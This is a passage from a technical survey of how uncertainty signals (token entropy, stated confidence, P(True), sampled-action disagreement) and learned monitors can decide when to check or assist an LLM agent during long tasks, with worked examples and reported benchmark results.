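The wording of the question also matters. Lin and colleagues asked agents how confident they were in the current action and how likely the whole task was to succeed. Late in long runs, the agents' confidence in the action was too low and their estimate of success was too high. A trigger for checking steps needs the confidence in the action, because the estimate of success may be low due to an earlier error that a check on the current step wouldn't fix.

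*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, describes a method called *P(True)*, in which the model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "True". To apply this to a step, a developer shows the model the transcript and the proposed action before the action runs. This takes one extra call per step, with a very short output, and requires the probability of only one token. The paper found that the judgments improved when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers, though generating those takes more compute. If a false belief led the model to propose the action, the same belief may lead it to approve the action, which is a risk with any checker built on the agent's own model.

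### Disagreement among sampled actions

Suppose an agent needs a shop's refund policy, and a developer samples ten possible next actions. Six open the help page, three search the site and one emails customer support. The vote entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

The *margin*, the gap between the two largest shares, is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. High entropy or a small margin indicates disagreement.

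Now suppose that, of the six samples that open the help page, two use a link at the top, two use a link at the bottom and two enter the address. If the software counts these as different actions, the votes split 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The entropy rises to 2.25 bits and the margin falls to 0.1, although the agent is no less sure what to do. The extra 0.95 bits are the help-page group's share of the votes (0.6) multiplied by the entropy within that group (log₂ 3). Searching the site also becomes the most common action, so a majority vote would choose it.

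Merging actions that differ causes the opposite error, making the entropy too low. If the software treats opening the help page and searching the site as the same action, the split is 9 to 1 and the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Entropy and margin can rank steps differently. A 6–4 vote split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a margin of 0.2, while a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an entropy of 1.77 bits and a margin of 0.5. The second split is therefore more uncertain by entropy but less uncertain by margin. This makes margin a natural choice when the check is an arbiter choosing between two strong candidates. Lee and colleagues found that triggers based on either measure gave better accuracy for the compute used.

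*Semantic entropy* does the merging automatically for text. A language-inference model tests whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, the answers go in the same group $C$. The entropy is then calculated over groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{C} p(C)\log p(C), \qquad p(C)=\sum_{s \in C} p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of sampled answer $s$. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace $p(C)$, which gives the same calculation as the merged vote above. This simpler version may even work better. Li, Yu and colleagues compared the two on the final answers of eight complete runs per task. Across two models and three benchmarks, counting samples gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84, while using probabilities gave 0.54 to 0.75.

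Actions are harder to group than answers. Lin and colleagues point out that two differently worded database queries can return the same result, while two identical requests can return different results if the data changed in between. Whether two clicks are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do. A developer therefore needs a rule for each kind of task, such as comparing the pages that two clicks would open.

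Even after perfect merging, the votes alone don't show whether they are split because several actions would work or because the agent doesn't know which would. For example, opening the help page and searching the site are different actions, but both might lead to the refund policy. Oh and colleagues call this solution multiplicity.

Sampling works with closed models and is safe as long as the agent doesn't execute the sampled actions. However, it can miss rare alternatives: if a model would choose a different action 10 percent of the time, ten samples will all agree in 35 percent of cases. Cost is the bigger problem, because sampling happens at every step. Ten samples could easily cost more than one call to a verifier, and in the fifty-step example, a trigger lost its advantage well before it cost as much as the check.

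### From steps to whole runs

Oh et al. found that only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks label every turn. Researchers therefore usually combine the uncertainty scores for each step into one score per run and test whether it predicts the final result. They commonly use the mean, the maximum or the last step's score.

Suppose run A has an entropy of 1.0 bits at step 4 and 0.1 at its nine other steps, while run B has 0.3 at all ten. Run B looks more uncertain by the mean and by the last step, but run A looks more uncertain by the maximum. The choice of summary can make a large difference in practice. In one of Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, the mean probability of the agent's actions gave an AUROC of 0.73, while the probability of the first action alone gave 0.23, far worse than guessing.

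Multiplying the step confidences is also an unreliable way to estimate a run's chance of success, even if each is calibrated, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product is 25 percent. If one misunderstanding would ruin both steps, they succeed or fail together and the run succeeds 50 percent of the time. If success at one step always means failure at the other, the run never succeeds.

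A signal that perfectly separates failing runs from successful ones may still not show which step to check. For example, a signal might be 0.9 at every step of failing runs and 0.1 at every step of successful ones. Its AUROC for predicting run failure is 1.0, but every step within a failing run has the same score.

Testing on labelled steps doesn't fully solve the problem if the steps come from many runs. Suppose half the runs fail, every run has ten steps, and each failing run contains one bad step. Pooling all the steps gives the same signal an AUROC of 0.76 for finding bad steps, because it separates failing runs from successful ones. Its AUROC within any one run is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues pooled steps from different runs, so part of their 0.62 may come from differences between runs. They did pair successful and failed runs of the same task, which should reduce the effect.

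### How the signals compare

Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's confidence is more informative than simply knowing how many steps it has taken. At each step, they predicted the final result from the agent's stated chance of success, from the product of its step confidences so far, or from the step number alone. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents had up to 50 steps. The AUROCs were:

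| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The step number worked well as a signal on ALFWorld because successful runs ended early and failing ones continued towards the limit. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, both confidence measures beat the step number, which was no better than chance. The long runs used only small models, so stronger agents may do better on long runs.

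The step number would be a poor trigger because it would put every check at the end of the run, but on ALFWorld the first error came on average about a third of the way through for the Qwen agent and a fifth of the way through for the Llama agent. Their average stated confidence in the wrong action was 0.86 and 0.84, respectively. For Llama, this was close to its usual level, because about 96 percent of its steps were right and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points below its accuracy both early and late in the run. A trigger based on low stated confidence would have missed many of these errors.

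Bouchard and Chauhan compared more kinds of signal, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. For each model and task set, they took the best result from each family of signals. The average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for agreement between the actions in repeated runs. Taking the best result favours families with more variants, but token probabilities scored lowest despite having the most. No family was reliable everywhere. P(True) scored 0.75 to 0.85 on one set of function-calling tasks and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline customer service.

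The agreement signal needed three extra complete runs per task, so it can't guide checks during a run. When only the next action was resampled, on the airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, disagreement predicted the run's result with an AUROC of at most 0.59. Disagreement could still be better at finding individual wrong steps, which this test didn't measure.

Because these results are so uneven, a developer should test a low-compute signal on labelled steps from the intended task before using one that needs multiple samples. The table compares the options, where $k$ is the number of samples.

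| Signal | Extra cost per step | Needs token probabilities? | When it is ready | Typical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | None | Yes | Once the action is written | Exploration or a choice of wording |
| Perplexity | None | Yes | Once the action is written | Unusual names or phrasing |
| Stated confidence | One line of text | No | With the action | A habit of giving high, round numbers |
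| P(True) | One short call | Yes, for one token | After a second call | A false belief behind both action and judgment |
| Vote entropy or margin | About $k$ generations | No | After sampling | Equally good actions or unmerged duplicates |
| Semantic entropy | About $k$ generations and up to $k^2$ comparisons | Optional | After sampling and grouping | Actions grouped wrongly |

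## Testing whether a signal finds the critical steps in advance

A signal can guide checks during a run only if it rises before the agent makes its mistake, or in the often short time afterwards when a correction can still work.

Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated failed coding runs and found a median of one step between the decisive error and the point where the run could no longer succeed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures this gap by restarting 47 failed software runs from different points and tracking how often the continuations succeed. The decisive step came a median of 28 percent of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. On either estimate, a signal that becomes informative only near the end of a run comes too late to guide checks during it.

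### Confidence during a run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues tested when the common signals become informative. They ran five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, eight times on each of 646 questions from three deep-research benchmarks. The agents could search the web and read pages. At every step, the agent stated its confidence and the researchers recorded its token probabilities. For runs with at least 11 steps, they measured how well each signal predicted the final result using only the first 10 percent of the run, then the first 20 percent, and so on.

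At the final step, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, none reached 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

The main prompt was about how likely the current action was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed, which may partly explain the weakness. But Li, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested two prompts about reaching the right final answer, with one model on two benchmarks.

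They attribute the late rise to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 65 to 70 percent confidence, then switched to the Nobel Prize clue. It then combined the two clues, with 55 percent confidence, and found the right person. Its early confidence was about searches it later dropped. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three benchmarks for these agents, 87 percent of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run.

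If this explanation is right, confidence should become more informative after the last switch, and it did. Its correlation with the final result was below 0.15 in the five steps before the switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Some of that rise may be because the later steps are nearer the end of the run. A live trigger couldn't use this pattern, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run is over.

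The agents were also overconfident. Halfway through, their average stated confidence was 77 percent, but only 31 percent of the runs succeeded. Overconfidence makes a fixed threshold hard to choose. Flagging runs with confidence below 90 percent at the halfway point caught 96 percent of failing runs, but only 64 percent of the flagged runs failed, barely above the average failure rate of 62 percent. At the final step, the same threshold caught 76 percent of failing runs, and 88 percent of the flagged runs failed.

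Li, Yu and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on an agent's confidence. One made the agent stop and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80 percent. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90 percent, restarted the task with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models on all three benchmarks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the methods differ in what the agent does as well as when it does it. Restarting also suits research tasks unusually well, since a web search leaves nothing to undo.

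Coding may be different, because an agent that edits files constrains its own later choices. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, half the runs contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per run. Stated confidence had a halfway AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. On BrowseComp research tasks, a second model read one agent's runs and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Its halfway AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. All these figures compare runs of different tasks, which can make a signal look more useful than it is.

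### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other once. Without using any information from the run itself, a predictor could give every attempt at the easy task a 10 percent chance of failure and every attempt at the hard task a 90 percent chance.

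The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are of the same task and get the same score, so each pair counts as half right. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the predictor's scores don't separate failures from successes within either task.

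With more tasks, same-task pairs become a tiny share of the total. If $w$ is that share, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ compares runs of one task by one model and $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares all other pairs. In the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was at most 0.0007. A monitor could therefore go from guessing to perfect at telling apart runs of the same task, and this alone would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

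They used datasets in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly, including 80,036 runs by Llama-3 models and 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder, and calculated both kinds of AUROC:

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, Llama-3 runs | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns, Llama-3 runs | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour in the first 20 turns, Llama-3 runs | 0.746 | 0.653 |
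| Behaviour in the first 2 to 20 turns, Qwen3-Coder runs | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |

Monitors published by other groups did no better after one step, with within-task AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.52. Predictions improved later in a run but were worse for stronger agents. Across 17 models on one benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but this suggests that a monitor developed on a weak agent may not work on its successor.

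An early probe of a model's internal activations may recognise a hard task without carrying any information about how the current attempt is going. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple probes can predict failure from the first round of interaction. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar probes on two other models, the within-task AUROCs averaged 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. From the same activations, they could identify almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working in. For one of the two models, they could rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

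Knowing how hard a task is still helps in deciding where to use compute. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed token budget, ranking tasks by another model's success rate led to up to 3.5 times as many solved tasks as taking them in turn. Adding an early monitor to stop unpromising runs didn't improve on this, and would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to do so. A misplaced check wastes less than a run stopped by mistake, so checks could help with a weaker signal, but a trigger with an early AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 would do little better than chance. A developer can use difficulty to decide which tasks get more checks, but needs something else to decide when to make them during a task.

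*Last Step Matters* pools all the questions in a benchmark, so its results have the same problem. The better halfway figures on coding tasks may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. Li, Yu and colleagues did split one agent's BrowseComp questions into easy, medium and hard groups. Within each group, the AUROC of confidence was 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last switch and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it, so differences in difficulty don't explain all of the late rise.

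*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. Its methods convert each action and its result into a list of numbers that captures their meaning, then compare a new run with earlier successes and failures on the same task. For finished runs, the best method reached within-task AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the agent and benchmark. Another version predicted a run's outcome while it was under way and abstained when unsure. On a customer-service benchmark, it made a confident prediction before the end in 45 percent of runs, and 84 percent of those predictions were right. On a function-calling benchmark, the figures were 37 and 90 percent, but on a medical benchmark, its accuracy was close to chance.

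If the stopped runs were of typical length, these predictions came a little after the halfway point. The method also needs several labelled runs of the same task, so it suits an agent that handles the same request many times a day but not one that faces a new problem each time. The mid-run accuracy figures combine different tasks, so some of the accuracy may again come from differences between tasks that usually succeed and tasks that usually fail.

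### Finding the first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested whether models can find the step where a run goes wrong. They had people mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use at a terminal, and bioinformatics, and built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from these runs. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution.

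Six large models then read complete runs and tried to identify the first mistake. The best found the exact step in 26.8 percent of failed software runs and 32.3 percent of failed computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22 percent of software runs and came within three steps of it in 49 percent. The best model found the exact step in 63 percent of the bioinformatics runs, which averaged only nine steps. Newer models may do better, but these models had access to how each run ended, which a check during the run would not have.

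Rahman and colleagues describe detecting that a run contains a mistake as easier than locating the mistake. The judges' best F1 scores for detection, which combine precision and recall, were 70 percent on software and 88 percent on computer use. However, calling every run faulty would have scored 68 and 86 percent, because so many runs in the benchmark contained mistakes. The judges did clearly better than that only on the short bioinformatics runs, where they scored 80 percent compared with 54.

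They also trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier called Scout on 1,904 labelled runs. Because most steps are right, a verifier can look accurate by approving everything. To prevent this, the training reward multiplied the share of right steps that Scout approved by the share of wrong steps it caught, so a verifier that approved every step would score zero. On held-out runs, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models.

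Scout also helped choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the attempt it rated highest gave a success rate of 90.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro picked and 81.8 percent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, Scout's picks succeeded 78.0 percent of the time, barely ahead of 77.4 percent for Gemini 3.0 Flash's. These results show that a small model, which takes little enough compute to run often, can learn to judge runs well. Because the attempts were already finished, the results don't show that Scout can flag a mistake in time to correct it.

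### Why clustered errors favour early checks

Agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of the runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72 percent in software engineering, where tests expose errors and confirm fixes, but 19 percent in computer use. Within each domain, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to the rate. An early check is therefore most useful where the environment gives little feedback, because the agent is unlikely to correct the error later.

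Mistakes also came in clusters. After a right step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4 and 58.1 percent, or 11 to 14 times as high. At these rates, a run of wrong steps would last an average of 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. If each mistake in a run causes the next, correcting the first would prevent about one more on average.

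But clustering alone doesn't prove that one mistake causes another. Suppose nine runs in ten are flawless, and in the tenth each step has an independent 50 percent chance of being wrong. A step would be wrong 50 percent of the time after a wrong step and 2.6 percent of the time after a right one, a ratio of 19, even though no step affects any other. Two model judges provided better evidence by classifying each mistake as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. By the main judge's count, the share of new mistakes fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. The two judges agreed only moderately, but the second found the same decline.

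A trigger can also look better than it is because mistakes cluster within runs. The computer-use part of Scout's training data contains 6,257 wrong steps in 829 faulty runs. A trigger that missed the first wrong step in every faulty run and caught all the others would have a recall of 87 percent. In the software part, which has fewer wrong steps per run, its recall would be 65 percent. Evaluators should therefore measure recall on first wrong steps separately.

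Once a check has found a wrong step, though, the steps after it are good candidates for checking, since their error rate of 40 to 58 percent is far above most break-even rates. Early checking also has to extend past the opening steps, because the median first mistake in TRAVERSE came at step 14 in software runs and step 7 in computer-use runs, with a wide spread around both.

### How reliable the labels are

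All these results depend on someone identifying the mistake after the run is over. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed well on where it was, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But at least some of them could see a model's suggestions while they worked, which may have raised the figure. Agreement was much lower in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where runs averaged 156 steps. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40 percent of the time and chose steps more than 20 apart 38 percent of the time. The best automatic method matched the final label in 24 percent of runs, but because the annotators disagreed so often, some of its misses may be defensible answers.

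In about 43 percent of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, no single step was decisive and the failure built up gradually. *DoVer* (2025), which tests explanations of failures by editing a run and replaying it, also notes that many failures can be repaired in more than one way. To catch gradual failures, a trigger has to respond to a trend over many steps. An evaluation that leaves them out covers only the failures that are easiest to describe.

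An agent may do nothing wrong until halfway through a failed run, so labelling every step as bad can mislabel the earlier ones. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by finding the first critical error that the agent never corrected and treating every step before it as sound. Developers can train a monitor on these hindsight labels, provided the monitor's input at each step includes only what was available at the time.

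### A test on a developer's own logs

A developer's own test of a signal needs two parts, one for failing runs and one for bad steps.

For failing runs, the developer runs the same agent about ten times on each of a set of typical tasks, recording the signal at every step. Only tasks with both successes and failures can show whether the signal distinguishes between attempts. For each such task, the developer takes the signal at a fixed step, such as the fifth or tenth, and calculates the AUROC. The average over tasks, weighted by the number of pairs each provides, is

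$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i A_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the AUROC for task $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of pairs, found by multiplying its successes by its failures. Checkpoints set at a percentage of the run give misleading results, because a live monitor doesn't know how long the run will be. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested one published monitor, its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25 percent mark but 0.57 at a fixed step with about the same number of steps visible.

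The test needs a lot of data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 tasks with mixed results in one of their tests and could reliably detect an AUROC as low as about 0.55. With 20 such tasks, the same calculation puts the lowest detectable AUROC at about 0.64. Only 35 to 41 percent of the tasks in that dataset had mixed results over ten attempts, so finding 20 would take 50 to 60 tasks and more than 500 runs.

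To test whether a signal finds bad steps, two people who can't see the signal independently mark the first mistake in each of a sample of failed runs, and note the runs where they disagree or find no single mistake. The developer then applies the trigger to each run in order, as it would work live, and counts how often it flags the first mistake or one of the next few steps. The developer should compare this result with the same number of checks placed at random and at regular intervals. In a 30-step run, for example, checks on three different steps chosen at random have a 10 percent chance of covering any given step, and about a 28 percent chance of covering that step or either of the next two. The developer should set the threshold on one group of tasks and measure the result on another.

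Restarting a few runs from the flagged steps can show whether the choice there mattered, but one restart isn't enough. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes an agent that fixed a bug after choosing to read the test file at turn 3, but failed when restarted from that point with the documentation instead. The paper warns that a single pair of runs doesn't establish the cause. If both choices led to success half the time, half of all such pairs would still contain one success and one failure. Even with 20 continuations from each choice, chance alone could produce a gap of 30 percentage points, so a developer should test only a few steps and restart from each one many times.

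## Predicting where a check will help

A signal that reliably finds mistakes can still direct checks to the wrong steps, because a check can't fix every mistake. The earlier examples used the same repair rate, $r$, for every step, but in practice it varies.

Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of error at each of two steps. At the first, it chooses between two ways to read a file, and a check can try both and see which works. At the second, it has to enter a customer's account number that it never looked up. Voting among five samples would add no information there, because each sample would be a guess. If an error costs 10 dollars and a harmless check costs 1 dollar, a check that fixes 80 percent of errors is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 2.20 dollars at the file step. At the account step, the check fixes nothing and loses 1 dollar. It would be more useful at a file step with only a 15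 percent chance of error, where it would be worth 0.20 dollars.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often cases with equal risk differ in how much they benefit from intervention in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They replayed household tasks from ALFWorld and tried three options from the same point: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When a trained predictor gave a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent. The two groups were mixed together along the scale, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating the score doesn't help, because it changes the numbers without changing their order.

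They then kept the predictor's inputs and design the same but trained it to predict the payoff from handing over instead of the chance of failure. In a test with an idealised expert, the average payoff lost through wrong decisions fell from 0.51 to 0.09 units. In a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on payoffs handed over in 35 percent of runs and succeeded in 45 percent. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over in 48 percent of runs and succeeded in 37 percent. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the help was weaker.

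### When high entropy predicts less benefit

In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether token entropy predicts the benefit of extra computation. They used three small models in six environments, including HotpotQA, the simulated shop WebShop, the APPS programming problems, and FEVER, where the agent checks claims against Wikipedia. In most environments, the extra computation consisted of trying each of the agent's five most likely actions five times in a copy of the environment, looking three steps ahead, and choosing the action with the highest average score.

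The table gives the correlation between entropy and benefit in the four environments with usable data from all three models. A positive number means the extra computation helped more when entropy was high.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
| WebShop | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |
| FEVER | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
| APPS | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |

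The usual rule of checking when entropy is high suits all three models on WebShop, but only one of the three on FEVER. The exact values are uncertain, since a separate analysis in the same paper gives −0.041 instead of −0.327 for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA. On held-out steps from four environments, entropy alone predicted benefit with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56. Entropy therefore looks like a weak predictor whose direction varies by model and task, and checking when entropy is low instead wouldn't make it a good one.

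The paper explains the reversals with a mixture of two kinds of step. At some steps the agent has several workable options, so higher entropy means more to gain from comparing them. At others it lacks the information any comparison would need, and higher entropy means the extra computation is more likely to mislead it. If $H$ is entropy and $U$ is the benefit, then, apart from random noise,

$$U_{\text{options}} = \beta H, \qquad U_{\text{missing}} = -\alpha H$$

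where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. Let $m$ be the share of steps with missing information. If entropy has the same distribution at both kinds of step, the overall slope is the weighted average of the two:

$$(1-m)\beta + m(-\alpha) = \beta - (\alpha+\beta)m$$

The slope, and with it the correlation, is zero when

$$m^* = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If the two effects are equally strong, the sign changes when half the steps lack information. If the positive effect is twice as strong, it changes when two thirds do. A new model can move an environment across this point, because whether a step lacks information depends on what the model already knows.

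The mixture is hard to test because nobody can observe $m$ directly. Li, Huang and colleagues tried to change $m$ on HotpotQA. Giving the agent the right evidence in advance raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as the formula predicts. Limiting the evidence it could find should have lowered the correlation, but raised it to +0.12. The mixture is a plausible explanation, but only the first of these two results supports it.

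### Learning from randomly chosen steps

The paper's own gate, DIAL, learns from data whether each signal should make a check more or less likely. For each pairing of model and environment, it makes 50 practice runs and flips a coin at every step to decide whether to test the extra computation. At the steps it tests, it compares the agent's own action with the computation's choice from the same saved state. It then fits a logistic regression to predict where the computation's choice scores higher, using features such as entropy, the step number and the number of available actions.

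Developers have to choose the steps at random because choosing them with a trigger would bias the data. Suppose checks help at 60 percent of low-entropy steps and 10 percent of high-entropy ones. A developer who collects data only where entropy is high will see checks help 10 percent of the time and conclude that they rarely help. Nothing in the data would show that the trigger was selecting the wrong steps.

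DIAL had a higher success rate than all six methods with rules for using compute fixed in advance in 16 of 18 pairings. With Qwen3-4B on WebShop, it succeeded on 43.8 percent of tasks. This was about the same as using the extra computation at every step, but DIAL used less than half the tokens.

To test how much direction mattered, Li, Huang and colleagues reversed the sign of every weight in the trained gate. Success fell from 49.8 to 13.0 percent on FEVER, from 95.2 to 58.2 percent on HotpotQA and from 43.8 to 20.6 percent on WebShop. It fell by less than 3 points in the other three environments. The paper describes a reversed gate as worse than no extra computation. That was true on FEVER, where the unaided agent succeeded 37 percent of the time, but on HotpotQA and WebShop the agent still did better with the reversed gate than with no extra computation.

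These results may not carry over to ordinary checks, because the extra computation ranked actions by the environment's own score, which a deployed agent rarely has. In most environments, the computation chose the highest-scoring action from a set that included the agent's own, so its choice could never score lower than the agent's. The training labels therefore missed any harm that appeared later in the run. This may be why DIAL did badly on Plancraft, a crafting game in which constant extra computation cut success from 29.8 to 22.8 percent and DIAL reached only 23.3 percent.

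### Trying help at every step

The replays by Li, Duan and colleagues avoid this gap by running every continuation to the end of the task. The 82,000 or so continuations come from AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, with agents built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. At each step, the researchers tried four kinds of help:

- The agent's own model reflects on its progress towards the goal.
- A critic investigates in a copy of the environment and suggests a correction.
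- A stronger model writes the next action.
- An advisor gives guidance based on a note of mistakes the agent has made on other tasks.

Of 14 uncertainty signals, those that best separated failing runs from successful ones were not the best at finding the steps where help worked. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True), in which the model judges its own action, was worse than chance at detecting Qwen's failing runs, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yet it was the most consistent predictor of where help worked, better than chance for both agents and all four kinds of help. It was still a weak predictor, and for the advisor's help, its median correlation with the benefit within a run was only 0.15.

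Whether a run could be saved correlated moderately across the four kinds of help (0.17 to 0.66), but the best place to act within a run barely did (0.02 to 0.19). Some of this difference between kinds of help may be chance, because each result comes from a single continuation. But the results suggest that a developer who switches from a critic to a stronger model shouldn't assume that the old trigger will still pick the right steps.

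The agent's first mistake was also a poor guide to where help would be useful. In runs that help could save, the first mistake, judged in hindsight, was usually in the last third of the run, while help was most useful in the middle. Help gained less after a step judged wrong than after a step judged right. One possible reason is that help arrived only after the step was complete, too late to prevent the mistake.

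### Estimating the benefit and limiting the harm

Li, Duan and colleagues used these results to train a monitor called VoS, short for Value of Steering. For each step, it estimates how much help would change the final score:

$$V(t) = E[\Delta(t) \mid \text{signals}]$$

Here $\Delta(t)$ is the measured change in score from helping at step $t$, and the signals are the 14 uncertainty measures and the step number. This applies the value-of-computation idea, using measured outcomes instead of theoretical ones. VoS can act during a run, at the first step where the estimate passes a threshold, or after the run, by rolling back to the step with the highest estimate. Both versions use the advisor's help, because choosing among the four kinds of help at each step brought no consistent improvement.

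The threshold limits how often VoS disturbs runs that would have succeeded anyway. Help can only make these runs worse, and at a random step it cut their average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. To set the threshold, VoS takes the highest estimate from each successful training run. With 100 such runs and a 10 percent limit, it picks a threshold that only ten of those estimates exceed. The researchers used the training data to choose limits between 5 and 30 percent. VoS may exceed the limit on new runs, since they may differ from the training runs.

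The table shows the score on each benchmark's own scale, in percent:

| Benchmark and agent | No help | Help during the run | Help after a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

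VoS outperformed giving no help in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points. Much of that gain comes from the two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld, without which the average would be 4.9 points. The gain was smallest for Qwen on AppWorld, at about 1 point, but helping in every run there would have lowered performance by 9.9 points. VoS also beat the best of five uncertainty-triggered methods in 11 of the 12 settings, and by 2.9 points on average.

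Some of the improvement comes from giving the agent another try. Li, Duan and colleagues measured this by restarting runs from the same steps without any help and subtracting the resulting change from the gain with help. This reduced the gain after a rollback from 10.7 to 5.0 points for Gemma on ALFWorld, and eliminated the gain from help during the run for Qwen on AppWorld.

The choice of training target also mattered more after a rollback than during a run. For Gemma on AppWorld, training on failure labels instead of measured benefits gave 69.3 percent after a rollback, barely above the result with no help. During the run, it gave 72.5 percent, only 1.1 points below VoS. Live monitors may therefore gain less from the resource-intensive benefit measurements.

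### Predicting the benefit in games

*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning. At a chosen moment, the system copies the game, plays several continuations (usually seven), and resumes from the end of the best one. The available gain is the best continuation's score minus the average score. If three continuations score 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3, so the available gain is 6 − 3 = 3.

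The entropy of the agent's choice of action had almost no correlation with the available gain in any of the four games tested (−0.07 to +0.05). In the main one, a survival game called Craftax, all seven continuations began with the same action 85 percent of the time. The continuations differed mostly because of chance events in the game, which the agent's uncertainty about its own action wouldn't reflect.

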